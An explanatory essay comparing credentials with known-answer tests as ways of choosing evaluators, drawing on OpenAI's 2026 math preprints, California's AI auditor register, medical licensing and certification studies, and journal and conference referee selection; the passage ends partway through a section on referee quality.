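# Credentials and known-answer tests as ways of choosing reliable evaluators

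## Two ways of deciding whose judgement to trust

Institutions often act on expert judgements they cannot check. A journal editor prints a paper outside her own specialty because a referee found it sound, and a surgeon operates because a radiologist read a shadow on a scan as a tumour. Institutions therefore have to choose an *evaluator*, a person or AI system that judges the quality or correctness of someone else's work. Choosing one by training, examinations passed, rank, reputation or the good opinion of peers is *credentialing*. An institution can also use *known-answer validation*, which means giving candidates a set of cases whose correct answers it already has and trusting whoever makes the fewest mistakes.

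Hospitals, courts and journals have long relied mainly on credentials, while companies that hire people to label data for machine learning rely on tests. The choice has become more pressing now that language models also serve as evaluators, because a model has no degree or career.

### A proof that nobody has time to read

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical preprints, papers that no journal has yet reviewed, covering 372 groups of results. An unreleased model had produced most of the material. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* describes the resulting worry that checking hundreds of papers takes far longer than releasing them. Mathematicians typically spend months or years reviewing a single major result before they accept it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math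 Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Some of the papers come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician writes that she would need hours to check a stranger's proof line by line, whereas a program of this kind could check the logic for her if the stranger had written it in the right syntax. Earlier in the year, OpenAI supplied a Lean certificate for every result in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. But for the October release, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%, and Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half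 the results were released without full verification. Even when there is a Lean proof, people still have to judge whether the premises and conclusion typed into the computer match the intended theorem, because the computer confirms only that the conclusion follows from the premises.

OpenAI withdrew three of the preprints within a day. A sign error had broken the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 more. Fakti reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

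Suppose an editor receives one of the manuscripts that has no Lean proof and must decide by the end of the month whether to accept it. For her it is an *unverifiable case*, one whose correct answer nobody can establish when the judgement is needed. Somebody may formalise the proof next year, but that will be too late for her decision. OpenAI had written in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of such research-level arguments is hard to establish without expert review. So she needs a reader, but the obvious readers may not give her a reliable judgement. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts how a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have binned it. The mathematician also put one of the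 high-profile results to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, and the model called it "a serious hallucination".

An eminent reader may give up on a correct proof because it is badly written, and a chatbot may reject many correct proofs, so neither reaction settles whether a proof is right. The editor should weigh each reaction by how often that reader or model rejects correct proofs. If she has some proofs whose status she already knows, she can estimate this by testing the reader or model on them.

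### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

A *gold item* is a test case with an accepted correct answer, used to score an evaluator, and the set of accepted answers is the *answer key*. The October release contains material for gold items. The three withdrawn preprints and at least one of the papers that OpenAI corrected are known to contain flaws in their original wording. Manuscripts with a Lean proof are sound, or as close to it as possible, and the editor can remove the proof before she sends them to a referee.

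Suppose she mixes four flawed manuscripts with six sound ones and sends all ten to two referees. The verdicts below are invented.

| Manuscript | Answer key | Referee A | Referee B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flawed | flags | flags |
| 2 | flawed | flags | flags |
| 3 | flawed | flags | passes |
| 4 | flawed | passes | passes |
| 5 | sound | flags | passes |
| 6 | sound | passes | passes |
| 7 | sound | passes | passes |
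| 8 | sound | passes | passes |
| 9 | sound | passes | passes |
| 10 | sound | passes | passes |
| **Correct verdicts** | | **8 of 10** | **8 of 10** |

Both referees are right eight times out of ten, but they make different errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of flawed cases that an evaluator flags. Referee A flags three of the four flawed cases, or 75%, and Referee B flags two, or 50%. *Specificity* is the share of sound cases that an evaluator passes. A passes five of the six sound cases, or about 83%, and B passes all six, or 100%. A research group about to spend years building on the result would probably want A, since a missed flaw could waste all of that work. An editor who mostly fears turning away good papers might prefer B, who flagged no sound cases.

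The overall score also depends on the mix of cases. A referee who passes every manuscript without reading it gets six out of ten here. On 100 manuscripts, five of them flawed, he would get 95 right with a sensitivity of zero. Nobody knows the mix among OpenAI's unformalised papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae.

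Ten items are also very few. If Referee A flags three flawed manuscripts out of four, her true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 19% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). Thirty out of forty would narrow that to roughly 59% to 87%. Both ranges assume that the items are independent, which they are not in this example because three of the four flawed manuscripts trace back to the same sign error. A referee who spots that error once may get credit for it three times.

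Verdicts can lack reliability or validity. *Reliability* means giving the same verdict on the same case. If Referee A reads the ten manuscripts again next year and flags the same four, she is reliable. *Validity* means measuring what one intends to measure. The referee who passes everything is perfectly reliable, but those verdicts give the editor no information. A referee who consistently reacts to the prose fails in a subtler way. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of OpenAI's texts read like AI garbage and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. That may be a fair verdict on the writing, but an evaluator who flagged papers on that basis would be measuring style. If the flawed papers in a gold set happened to be the badly written ones, the evaluator's scores would not reveal the problem.

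### What each method has to assume

The editor wants to know *u*, the share of unverifiable cases a referee gets right, but she can never observe it when she needs it. Known-answer validation means inferring *u* from *g*, the share the referee gets right on gold items, which she can observe.

How strong the inference must be depends on its use. If she wants to say how likely a paper cleared by Referee A is to be sound, she needs *u* to be close to *g*, separately for flawed and for sound papers. If she only wants to choose between A and B, she needs whoever does better on the gold items to also do better on the rest, even if both do worse there. Both uses also require a correct answer key and referees who treat the test items as they would ordinary manuscripts.

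The weakness in this example is that the flawed gold items come from papers whose errors came to light soon after publication, the sign error within a day. Those may well be the easiest errors to find. Any mistakes left in the other manuscripts are ones that nobody has noticed yet, and a referee who catches 75% of the conspicuous errors might catch far fewer of those. Medical researchers use the term *spectrum bias* for the general problem of measuring accuracy on a mix of cases unlike the mix met in use.

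Relying on credentials requires more assumptions than relying on known-answer tests. An editor who sends a paper to a full professor in the right field assumes that the training and selection behind the title produced good judgement, or at least picked out people who had it. The editor also assumes that this judgement has lasted, that it extends to the paper's particular problem, and that the professor will read the manuscript carefully enough to use it. Any of these assumptions can be false while the professor still holds the title. The evidence for a credential is also usually about groups. It may show that holders do better on average than non-holders, as studies of physicians' examination scores and their patients' outcomes try to establish, but it gives the editor little help in choosing between two professors.

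Still, credentialing has the advantage of working where gold items do not exist. An editor who receives a new kind of argument may have no earlier manuscripts with settled answers, but still has to send the paper to somebody. A credential can also reflect years of varied work that ten test items could not sample, and its holder has something to lose by being careless. Validation often depends on credentials too, because someone has to decide what the correct answers are. Where no computer can do so, institutions usually turn to a panel of recognised experts, and the test then measures agreement with credentialed people.

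### Where the two overlap

A licensing examination is itself a known-answer test, since every question has an accepted answer and the examiners count the errors. Its distance from the work makes it a credential. A doctor may take it once, decades before she treats a particular patient. She answers questions written for an examination, knowing that she is being tested, and the examiners then report only that she passed, not which questions she got wrong.

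Hidden gold items, which are tasks with known answers, are at the opposite end of the range from credentials. Firms that hire people to label data mix these items into the ordinary work, where workers cannot tell them from the rest, and so get a running score of performance on the job itself. Other tests fall between the two and differ in how recent they are, how closely they resemble the work, and whether the person knows about them. A proficiency check every few years on realistic cases is somewhere in the middle. It is more useful to ask how closely a test matches the conditions of the job than to classify it as a credential or a known-answer test.

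The same holds for an *AI judge*, a language model that scores or compares outputs. A team may choose one because a famous company made it or because it tops a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test score. Leaderboard scores often do come from questions with known answers, but other people chose those questions for their own purposes, so for the team's task the ranking is roughly equivalent to a diploma. For example, International Business Times notes that AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition whose problems have known answers, while open research questions are harder and slower to verify. An editor who let such a model referee research papers because of that result would be relying on a credential for solving problems, which is a different skill from finding errors in someone else's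 solution. To validate the model, she would have to test it on manuscripts like the ones she receives, some with known flaws, and repeat the test when the company replaces the model.

### California's register of AI auditors

Lawmakers now face this choice for the people who check AI systems. In September 2026 California became the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The statute text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered audit without registration from January 2029. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs the responsible agency to open the register by December 2027. An auditor must file its business details, the state laws it audits under, any certifications or accreditations, a description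 of its services, and an operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. An earlier version of the bill required documentation substantiating such claims. Auditors must also meet rules on independence and competence, which licensed accountants satisfy by following their own profession's rules. The law does not require auditors to be tested on known cases, although the agency may adopt further standards of competence.

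A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of state-designated auditors. According to the text published by CalMatters, applicants submit their qualifications and proposed methods, and the agency considers their technical expertise and independence. This law also contains no known-answer test. Before the bill passed, the software industry's trade group, BSA (2026), objected that applicants would not have to show minimum experience, a record of comparable work, recognised accreditation or independent validation of their methods. Only the last of these comes close to a test, and the others are further credentials. BSA had reason to look for faults, because it opposed the bill outright and prefers that companies assess their own systems, but the enacted text does not require any of the four for designation.

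## Medical licensing and board certification as predictors of patient outcomes

Nobody yet knows whether California's register will identify good AI auditors, because the job is new. But American doctors have taken national examinations for decades, and hospitals and insurers record what happens to their patients, so researchers can compare examination results with patient outcomes. People arguing about medical credentials often conflate three claims: that a doctor's examination score predicts how patients fare, that holding a certificate predicts it, and that requiring doctors to earn or renew the certificate improves care. Either of the first two would be enough for a hospital choosing between two applicants, but a regulator who makes every doctor take an examination is counting on the third.

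### From medical school to a certificate

Medical graduates must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a three-part exam, to practise in the United States. Step 1 covers the biomedical sciences, Step 2 covers clinical knowledge, and Step 3 covers treating patients without supervision. Doctors usually take Step 3 after they have begun residency, the years of supervised hospital training that follow medical school. The USMLE is the main assessment state medical boards use when deciding whether to grant a licence, according to Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*.

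Board certification is a credential doctors can earn in addition to a licence. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies doctors in internal medicine, the general medical care of adults. Candidates must have a medical degree, accredited training and an unrestricted licence, and pass the ABIM's examination. No state requires certification by law, but *Medical specialty certification in the United States* explains that in practice doctors need a current certificate to keep hospital privileges and a place on insurers' panels.

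Medical licensing and board certification both reduce an exam score to pass or fail, so a doctor who passes by one point receives the same credential as the top scorer. Examiners commonly set the pass mark by asking a panel of specialists to estimate how a barely competent doctor would do on each question, and the mark can change between sittings as the questions get harder or easier.

Until 1990 an ABIM certificate lasted for life. Doctors certified since then have had to renew theirs through a programme called Maintenance of Certification, which for a long time meant passing another examination every ten years. In 2022 the ABIM added an alternative, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA). Doctors taking the LKA answer up to 30 open-book questions a quarter, learn at once whether each answer was right, and get a pass or fail after five years (ABIM, 2025). This is closer than a single-day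 examination to the running score that data-labelling firms keep on their workers, though doctors know when they are being tested and may look up the answers.

### Do higher scorers' patients do better?

The most direct evidence on new doctors comes from *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), which followed 6,898 hospitalists, doctors who treat hospital inpatients, through 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019. All the patients had Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. The researchers divided the doctors into quarters by certification exam score and compared doctors within the same hospital, so that differences between hospitals could not produce the result. Patients of the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients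 of the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%), and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within a week. Doctors in the bottom quarter had also passed the exam (Medical Xpress, *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival*, 2024).

The 8% relative difference amounts to only about 2.8 deaths per 1,000 patients, since about 35 in every 1,000 died within seven days. The table shows this result with two others on the same scale.

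| Researchers | Doctors compared | Deaths counted | Average deaths per 1,000 | Relative difference | Fewer deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | top and bottom quarter, certification examination | within 7 days | 35 | 8.0% | 2.8 |
| Gray and colleagues | the same | within 30 days | 88 | 3.5% | 3.1 |
| ABIM | top and bottom quarter, LKA | within 7 days | about 51 (implied) | 8% | 4.1 |
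| Abulela and colleagues | one standard deviation apart, USMLE | in hospital | 27 | 6% (odds) | 1.6 |

The first two rows suggest that the gap opened in the first week and then stayed about the same size. If the doctors caused the whole gap, and each quarter of them treated about a quarter of the patients, roughly 320 more people would have lived had the bottom quarter matched the top. No hospital could have detected the difference from its own doctors' results. The average doctor in the data had 66 stays, with 2.3 expected deaths within a week, and a gap of 2.8 per 1,000 comes to about 0.2 of a death, which is far smaller than the variation due to chance. An examination score is weak evidence about a doctor, but it is probably better evidence than the doctor's own death count over a few years.

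Gray's team also tested whether patient outcomes were related to the "milestone" ratings that supervisors gave these doctors throughout residency, after watching them work. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings died 2.7% more often than patients of those with low ratings, a difference well within chance (the interval ran from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more). None of the other outcomes differed either. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths*, Gray takes this as support for standardised examinations over the subjective judgement of evaluators. That may go too far, because the ratings may have failed to predict outcomes because supervisors gave most trainees similar marks, and British results described below favour examiners who watch candidates at work.

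The LKA study in the table scored more than 4,000 hospitalists on their first year of questions and compared those scores with deaths among their patients in the two years before they started. The questions and feedback therefore cannot have improved that care. The score identified doctors whose patients were already doing better, which is useful for choosing a doctor but is not evidence that answering questions makes anyone a better one. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) reports that the comparison was between doctors in the same hospital, as in the earlier work. The absolute difference is larger than Gray's because more of these patients died, probably in part because the two years fell during the pandemic.

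Deaths are a crude measure of judgement, since most patients survive a mediocre decision. Unnecessary tests may be a better measure. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarises research from July 2026 on 7,089 general internists and their 898,365 Medicare patients. After adjustment, 28.6% of patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA) received at least one of 25 services that do patients little good, compared with 31.0% of patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. That is about 25 fewer patients per 1,000, roughly ten times the gap in deaths, though the harm is much milder. One of the two largest differences was in prostate cancer blood tests for men of 75 and over, which the doctor usually decides on alone and often should not order.

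### How much of the difference lies between doctors

Abulela's team worked with Pennsylvania records for 150,907 patients who had one of five common conditions, among them heart failure, pneumonia and stroke. These patients had 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. The team fitted a multilevel model, which splits the variation in deaths into a part between hospitals, a part between doctors within hospitals, and the rest. On the scale such models use (the logarithm of the odds of death), the variance between doctors was 0.19 and between hospitals 0.48, and the patient-level part is fixed by convention at 3.29. The doctors' share is therefore

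0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48 + 3.29) ≈ 5%

and the hospitals' share is 12%. Everything that distinguishes one doctor from another, including skill, experience, and any differences in their patients that the records miss, fits inside that 5%.

Examination scores explain little of the difference between doctors in patient deaths. Each additional standard deviation on the combined USMLE score was associated with an odds ratio of 0.94 (interval 0.89 to 0.99), a change of about 0.06 on the log scale. The square of that change is 0.0036, compared with a remaining variance between doctors of 0.20. The score therefore explains roughly 2% of the differences between doctors, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 in size between a doctor's score and the doctor's own effect on the odds of death. This calculation is rough, and the interval allows a correlation anywhere from almost zero to about 0.25.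 A hospital choosing between two candidates would learn little from such a score. A doctor's performance also varies from one kind of case to another, which a single total cannot show.

### Examinations and sanctions in Britain

Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, matched doctors' first attempts at two postgraduate examinations, one for general practitioners and one for hospital physicians, with sanctions by the General Medical Council, the regulator. Sanctions depend less on how ill a doctor's patients are than patient outcomes do. They range from a warning to removal from the medical register, and between 1% and 1.5% of the candidates received one. Across five exam papers, each taken by 17,000 to 37,000 doctors, sanctioned doctors had scored on average 0.68 standard deviations lower than the rest. The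 odds of a sanction were about 12 times higher for a doctor at the 2.5th percentile of marks than for one at the 97.5th.

Sanctions are rare even among doctors with twelve times the odds of receiving one. Wakeford's fitted equation predicts a 4% chance of a sanction for a doctor with a very low mark on the general practitioners' knowledge paper, and a 0.4% chance for one with a very high mark. Refusing to employ the low scorers would exclude 96 doctors with no sanction for every four with one. On the five exam papers, a randomly chosen sanctioned doctor had scored below a randomly chosen unsanctioned one 65% to 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

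The log odds fell in a straight line across the whole range of scores, with no bend at the point where a candidate becomes good enough. A pass mark therefore discards information about differences among those who pass and among those who fail. This may be unavoidable for a regulator who has to say yes or no, but a hospital that could see the scores would learn more from them than from the certificate.

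Both examinations include a clinical part. For general practitioners, examiners mark 13 consultations with actors playing patients, and these marks predicted sanctions better than the written paper did. An extra standard deviation on the clinical part was associated with 43% lower odds of a sanction, compared with 26% for the written paper, with the other score held constant in each case. The American ratings, by contrast, predicted nothing. One difference is that British candidates face set cases and formal marking, whereas American supervisors form an impression over months of working with the people they rate and have reasons to be lenient.

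The stress of being investigated does not seem to explain the low marks, although some doctors sat the examination afterwards. Doctors who took the general practitioners' written paper at least two years before their sanction did just as badly as those under investigation around the time they took it, and those who sat it two or more years after their sanction did somewhat better. Confounding is harder to rule out, because male doctors and doctors who trained abroad receive more sanctions, and marks also differ by sex, ethnicity and place of training. Within groups defined by all three, the average gap in marks shrank from 0.68 to 0.49 standard deviations, so group differences made up over a quarter of it.

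Many sanctions have little to do with medicine, because the regulator acts on misconduct, criminal convictions and ill health as well as on poor work. Knowing more medicine probably doesn't make doctors more honest. Wakeford's team suggests that studying well and behaving well draw on shared psychological processes. If so, examination results partly reflect traits that also affect conduct.

### Three reasons to doubt the prediction

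Most research on these examinations comes from the organisations that run them. Gray works for the ABIM, as do some of his co-authors. Abulela's team worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the USMLE data, and the data are not available to others. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a blog post about a 2024 paper by the same organisation that used the same Pennsylvania records, points out that no outside group can rerun the analysis. This matters even if the researchers are unbiased, because results can depend on the choice of model. The post cites an experiment in which 29 research teams analysed the same data on football referees with 29 different models and got odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. An odds ratio of 0.94 whose interval ends at 0.99 might not be distinguishable from 1 under other reasonable modelling choices.

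However, the ABIM's researchers have also published results unfavorable to certification, including one discussed below. The British sanctions came from a regulator that does not set the examinations, and they appear on a public register. Several research groups, using several examinations, have found associations in the same direction. Biased modelling is unlikely to explain all of these findings, though each estimate may well be too high.

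The blog's main objection is that nobody can attribute a patient's death to one doctor. Colleagues cover at night, specialists advise, radiologists read the scans and nurses notice when a patient gets worse. If records list the wrong doctor roughly at random, this should weaken the association and could not easily create it. Systematic sorting could create it, for example if high scorers tend to work in better teams within the same hospital or to get patients who are less sick. Comparing colleagues in one hospital removes differences between hospitals but not this sorting. There is also some evidence that the effects of teams and individual doctors depend on each other. In *Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care* (2019), which covers 1,301 internists, better-organised practices gave better care only where the doctor had scored well on the renewal examination.

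Residency programmes select applicants partly by USMLE score, so a student who scores slightly higher may get a better hospital, better teachers and later a better job. Patients may benefit from these advantages rather than from anything the examination measured. The blog suggests that the prestige of the medical school, or even the average income where the doctor was born, might predict patient outcomes as well.

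If licensing scores predict patient outcomes because high scorers get better training posts, they are as useful for choosing a doctor as they would be if they predicted outcomes through knowledge. But they are nearly useless for deciding how to educate doctors, because raising everyone's score would not create more good posts. The scores could also become less predictive if training programs stop selecting by them. That may now be happening with Step 1, which examiners have reported only as pass or fail since 2022.

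### The doctors nobody observes

All the American figures come from people who passed the USMLE. Those who never completed it have no patient outcomes to measure, so the data leave out the people one would expect to do worst. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Without the low scores, the remaining scores vary less, and the correlation between score and outcome is smaller than it would be among all candidates.

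A standard formula corrects for this. Let *r* be the correlation among those who passed, and let *k* be the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those who passed. The estimated correlation among all candidates is then

*r*′ = *k r* / √(1 + *r*²(*k*² − 1))

Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the bottom fifth never become doctors. The standard deviation of the rest is then about 0.76 of the original, so *k* is about 1.31. With the correlation of 0.13 worked out above,

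*r*′ = 1.31 × 0.13 / √(1 + 0.0169 × 0.72) ≈ 0.17

If the examination had kept out half the candidates, *k* would be 1.66 and the corrected figure about 0.21. The effect per standard deviation also grows. Since the spread of scores among all candidates is 1.31 times wider, an odds ratio of 0.94 becomes 0.94 to the power of 1.31, or about 0.92. Abulela's team is right that its result probably understates the link, but the predictor is still weak after the correction.

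The formula assumes that the straight-line relationship continues below the pass mark, where there is nobody to check it on. The British data help a little here. Postgraduate candidates already hold a licence, so those who fail keep seeing patients and stay in the records, and the relationship held for low scorers. The same data also show that restricting the sample can mislead badly. Among the 20,299 doctors who had taken all three parts of the hospital physicians' examination, first-part marks appeared to add nothing to the prediction (odds ratio 1.007). When the researchers statistically estimated the missing results for doctors who had dropped out, the first part became a predictor again (odds ratio 0.814).

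The correction is not appropriate for every purpose. A licensing board should use the corrected figure because it chooses among all candidates, but the smaller, uncorrected figure is the relevant one for a hospital, which hires only licensed doctors.

### Does holding the certificate predict anything?

Norcini, Weng and colleagues (2022) examined 184,115 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania from 2012 to 2017 in *Associations between initial American Board of Internal Medicine certification*, the usual source for the claim that certification matters. Before adjustment, 3.4% of the patients of never-certified internists died in hospital, compared with 2.6% of the patients of certified internists. After adjustment for the patients, the hospital and the doctor's age, sex and medical school, mortality was 15.9% lower for the certified group, or 5.1 fewer deaths per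 1,000 (interval 2.1 to 8.1). In ABIM's release *Hospitalized Heart Attack and Heart Failure Patients Die Less Frequently* (2022), a co-author who works for the board calls this a very large effect. ABIM also acknowledges there that the study design cannot establish causality, and certified and uncertified doctors differ in more than their exam scores.

The uncertified doctors were on average eight years older than the certified ones, more of their patients were in rural hospitals, and their hospitals treated fewer such cases. Adjusting for measured differences cut the gap from nearly 8 deaths per 1,000 to 5, but the effect of adjusting for unmeasured differences is unknown. Comparing doctors within the same hospital barely changed the estimate, which suggests that differences between hospitals do not explain the remaining gap. The comparison does not show why 337 internists had never obtained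 a certificate that most of their colleagues held. Some may have failed the examination, and others may never have finished the required training.

Abulela's team included certification alongside the USMLE score in two of its models. The certification term was not statistically significant, and the team left it out of the final model. The estimated odds ratio was about 0.86 (−0.15 on the log scale), close to Norcini's 0.835 but less certain. It also has a slightly different meaning, because it compares certified and uncertified doctors with equal USMLE scores. The two studies are not independent, since both use Pennsylvania records that overlap in 2017 and both come from organisations with a stake in examinations. Certified doctors probably have somewhat better patient outcomes, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

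Earlier research was mixed as well. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reviews a handful of studies comparing certified and uncertified doctors. In the largest, covering 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks, certified doctors were more likely to prescribe aspirin and beta-blockers, but their patients were just as likely to die. In another, of about 40,000 admissions, mortality was 15% lower among certified doctors' patients. The review also reports that after the body that accredits American hospitals began measuring them on standard treatments in 2002, the share of heart attack patients who got aspirin on admission rose from 78% to 93% in two years, a larger effect than any of the certification studies found.

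### Does requiring the certificate help?

Norcini's team also found 18.9% lower mortality among patients of doctors who had kept up their certification than among patients of those who had let it lapse. But doctors choose whether to renew, and those who don't may be winding down their practice or struggling. To measure the effect of the renewal requirement itself, researchers need to compare doctors who had to renew with doctors who didn't but are otherwise as similar as possible.

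Doctors board-certified in 1989 held their certificates for life, but a 1990 rule change required those certified in 1991 to renew within ten years. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compares 956 internists certified in 1991 with 974 certified in 1989, before and after the 1991 group's renewal deadline in 2001. The outcome was hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. These rose in both groups as the patients aged, from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 patients a year for the doctors who had to renew and from 37.0 to 61.4 for those exempt. The adjusted difference in growth was 0.1 per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. Costs grew by $167 less per patient for the doctors who had to renew, about 2.5% of the average.

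That is a fairly precise estimate of no effect on admissions, since even the optimistic end of the interval would mean a reduction of under 3%. *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014) says its results "neither rule out nor support" an effect on quality, which is fair because other outcomes might respond even though admissions did not. The renewal programme has changed since, and nobody has run an equivalent comparison for the LKA.

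In the same issue of the journal, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, by Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, compared 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifetime ones at four hospitals for military veterans. It found no significant difference on any of ten measures, such as blood pressure control and cancer screening. Teirstein and Cohen, writing under the same title, point out that these researchers had no conflict of interest. Teirstein, who founded a rival certifying body and so has an interest himself, takes the result as proof that renewal does nothing for patients, but a study with only 34 doctors in one group is too small to prove that. For aspirin after a heart attack, the confidence interval ran from 42% lower odds to 68% higher. For cancer screening, where the data were better, it ran from 11% lower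 to 1% higher, which leaves little room for a benefit from the time limit.

One older paper looks separately at how a single set of doctors scored on the renewal examination and whether they took it. In 2008 Holmboe and colleagues, some of them at the ABIM, found that internists in the top quarter on the examination were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to give diabetic patients the recommended tests and to send women for mammograms. Teirstein draws attention to a passage in the limitations section of *Association Between Maintenance of Certification Examination Scores and Quality of Care*. Doctors who had taken the examination did no better than doctors who had not. The researchers' explanation was that the two groups had done about equally well on their first certification examination. That is plausible, and it fits the LKA result, in which the better care came before the test.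 Good doctors score well on the examination but seem to be about as good without taking it.

*The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) reviewed research on national licensing examinations for the British regulator, which was then planning one. Only 24 of the 73 papers it examined contained evidence on whether the examinations were valid, and the rest were mostly opinion or description. Scores correlated with some patient outcomes and with complaints, but the review found no causal evidence that introducing an examination improves care. On renewing certification, *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites a tally of 33 findings, of which 16 were favourable to the programme, 14 showed no association and three were unfavourable.

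The lack of evidence that licensing examinations improve patient outcomes is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because they may have effects that comparisons of licensed doctors can't detect. Some people never apply to medical school because they expect to fail, others study harder because they expect to be tested, and schools adjust what they teach. The requirement to renew certification is easier to judge because it applies to people who are already doctors. So far, the best comparisons have found a small cost saving and no clear gain for patients.

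## How journals choose referees and what predicts a good review

A hospital choosing a doctor can check for a certificate based on an examination. A journal editor choosing a referee has no equivalent, because no organization tests people's ability to judge manuscripts. Editors rely instead on evidence that a person can do research, such as publications and academic rank, and on their personal acquaintance with the person. Several journals have tested whether these factors predict good reviews, and have mostly found only a weak relationship.

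### How an editor finds a referee

*Annals of Emergency Medicine*, an American medical journal, has documented how it chooses referees in detail because its editors do research on the process. New referees nominate themselves or are recommended by an editor, and each must already have published two peer-reviewed papers as first author (Houry, Green and Callaham 2012, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*). For each manuscript, the editor picks someone she knows or someone whose listed topics match in the journal's software. She also considers who is free and how good their past reports were (Callaham and Tercier 2007, *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*). Editors score every report from 1 to 5 and stop using referees who regularly get 1 or 2.

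The editor's first choice may also say no. Fox, Albert and Vines (2017), in *Recruitment of reviewers is becoming harder at some journals*, examined six journals in ecology and evolution. At four of them, the share of invitations that led to a review fell steadily, from an average of 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. But Zupanc (2023), in *It is becoming increasingly difficult to find reviewers*, found no rise between 2014 and 2021 in the number of invitations one physiology journal needed. Where refusals are common, even an editor who ranks candidates carefully may end up with a lower-ranked one.

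### Recruiting reviewers by the thousand

AI researchers publish largely at annual conferences, which have to find reviewers for all their submissions at once. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026). No organiser can know that many people, so conferences now require authors who submit papers to review, and set a minimum publication record for reviewers. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes the arrangement at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) describes the version used by the main computational linguistics conferences.

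| Venue | Minimum record for a reviewer | Who has to review |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Rolling Review, from May 2025 | two papers at the field's main venues and one more there or at a major AI venue | any qualified author, if asked |
| ICML 2026 | two papers as primary author, and the research experience of a second-year graduate student | one nominated author per paper, and anyone with four or more papers |
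| ICLR 2027 | one paper at a listed venue | one author per paper, and anyone with three or more papers |

Conferences have been relaxing their requirements for reviewers. ACL Rolling Review used to ask for three papers at the main venues, but dropped that requirement after complaints that it was too strict. In 2020, ICML required volunteers to have reviewed for a top conference before. It now accepts first-time reviewers and advises them to find a mentor, and its organisers may broaden the criteria further if they run short of reviewers.

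All of these rules count papers a person has written, and none requires evidence that the person can judge someone else's. ACL Rolling Review uses its rule because it wants reviewers who share the field's norms, so that authors don't face the standards of another community. ICLR worries that people at the start of their careers may miss common mistakes in experimental design. It also reports that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewer list, and that it accepted those that reached full review at about half the usual rate. This is evidence about who writes acceptable papers, and those people may or may not review well.

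### A model built from credentials

To test the link directly, Callaham and Tercier surveyed 430 referees at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about their academic rank, years since training, courses in critical appraisal, degrees in statistics, grants and committee work. The 306 who gave usable answers wrote 2,856 reviews of 1,484 manuscripts between 2002 and 2005. The journal's editors had routinely scored each review.

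The researchers then built two statistical models, one to separate acceptable reviews (3 to 5) from unacceptable ones (1 or 2), and the other to separate excellent reviews (4 or 5) from satisfactory ones (3). Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a funded project did not predict quality in either model. Referees at university-run hospitals did better in both, and their odds of writing an acceptable review were 1.85 times those of referees at other teaching hospitals. Experience of assessing grant applications predicted better reviews only in the first model, and a seat on an editorial board only in the second. Members of research ethics committees did worse in both, for unknown reasons.

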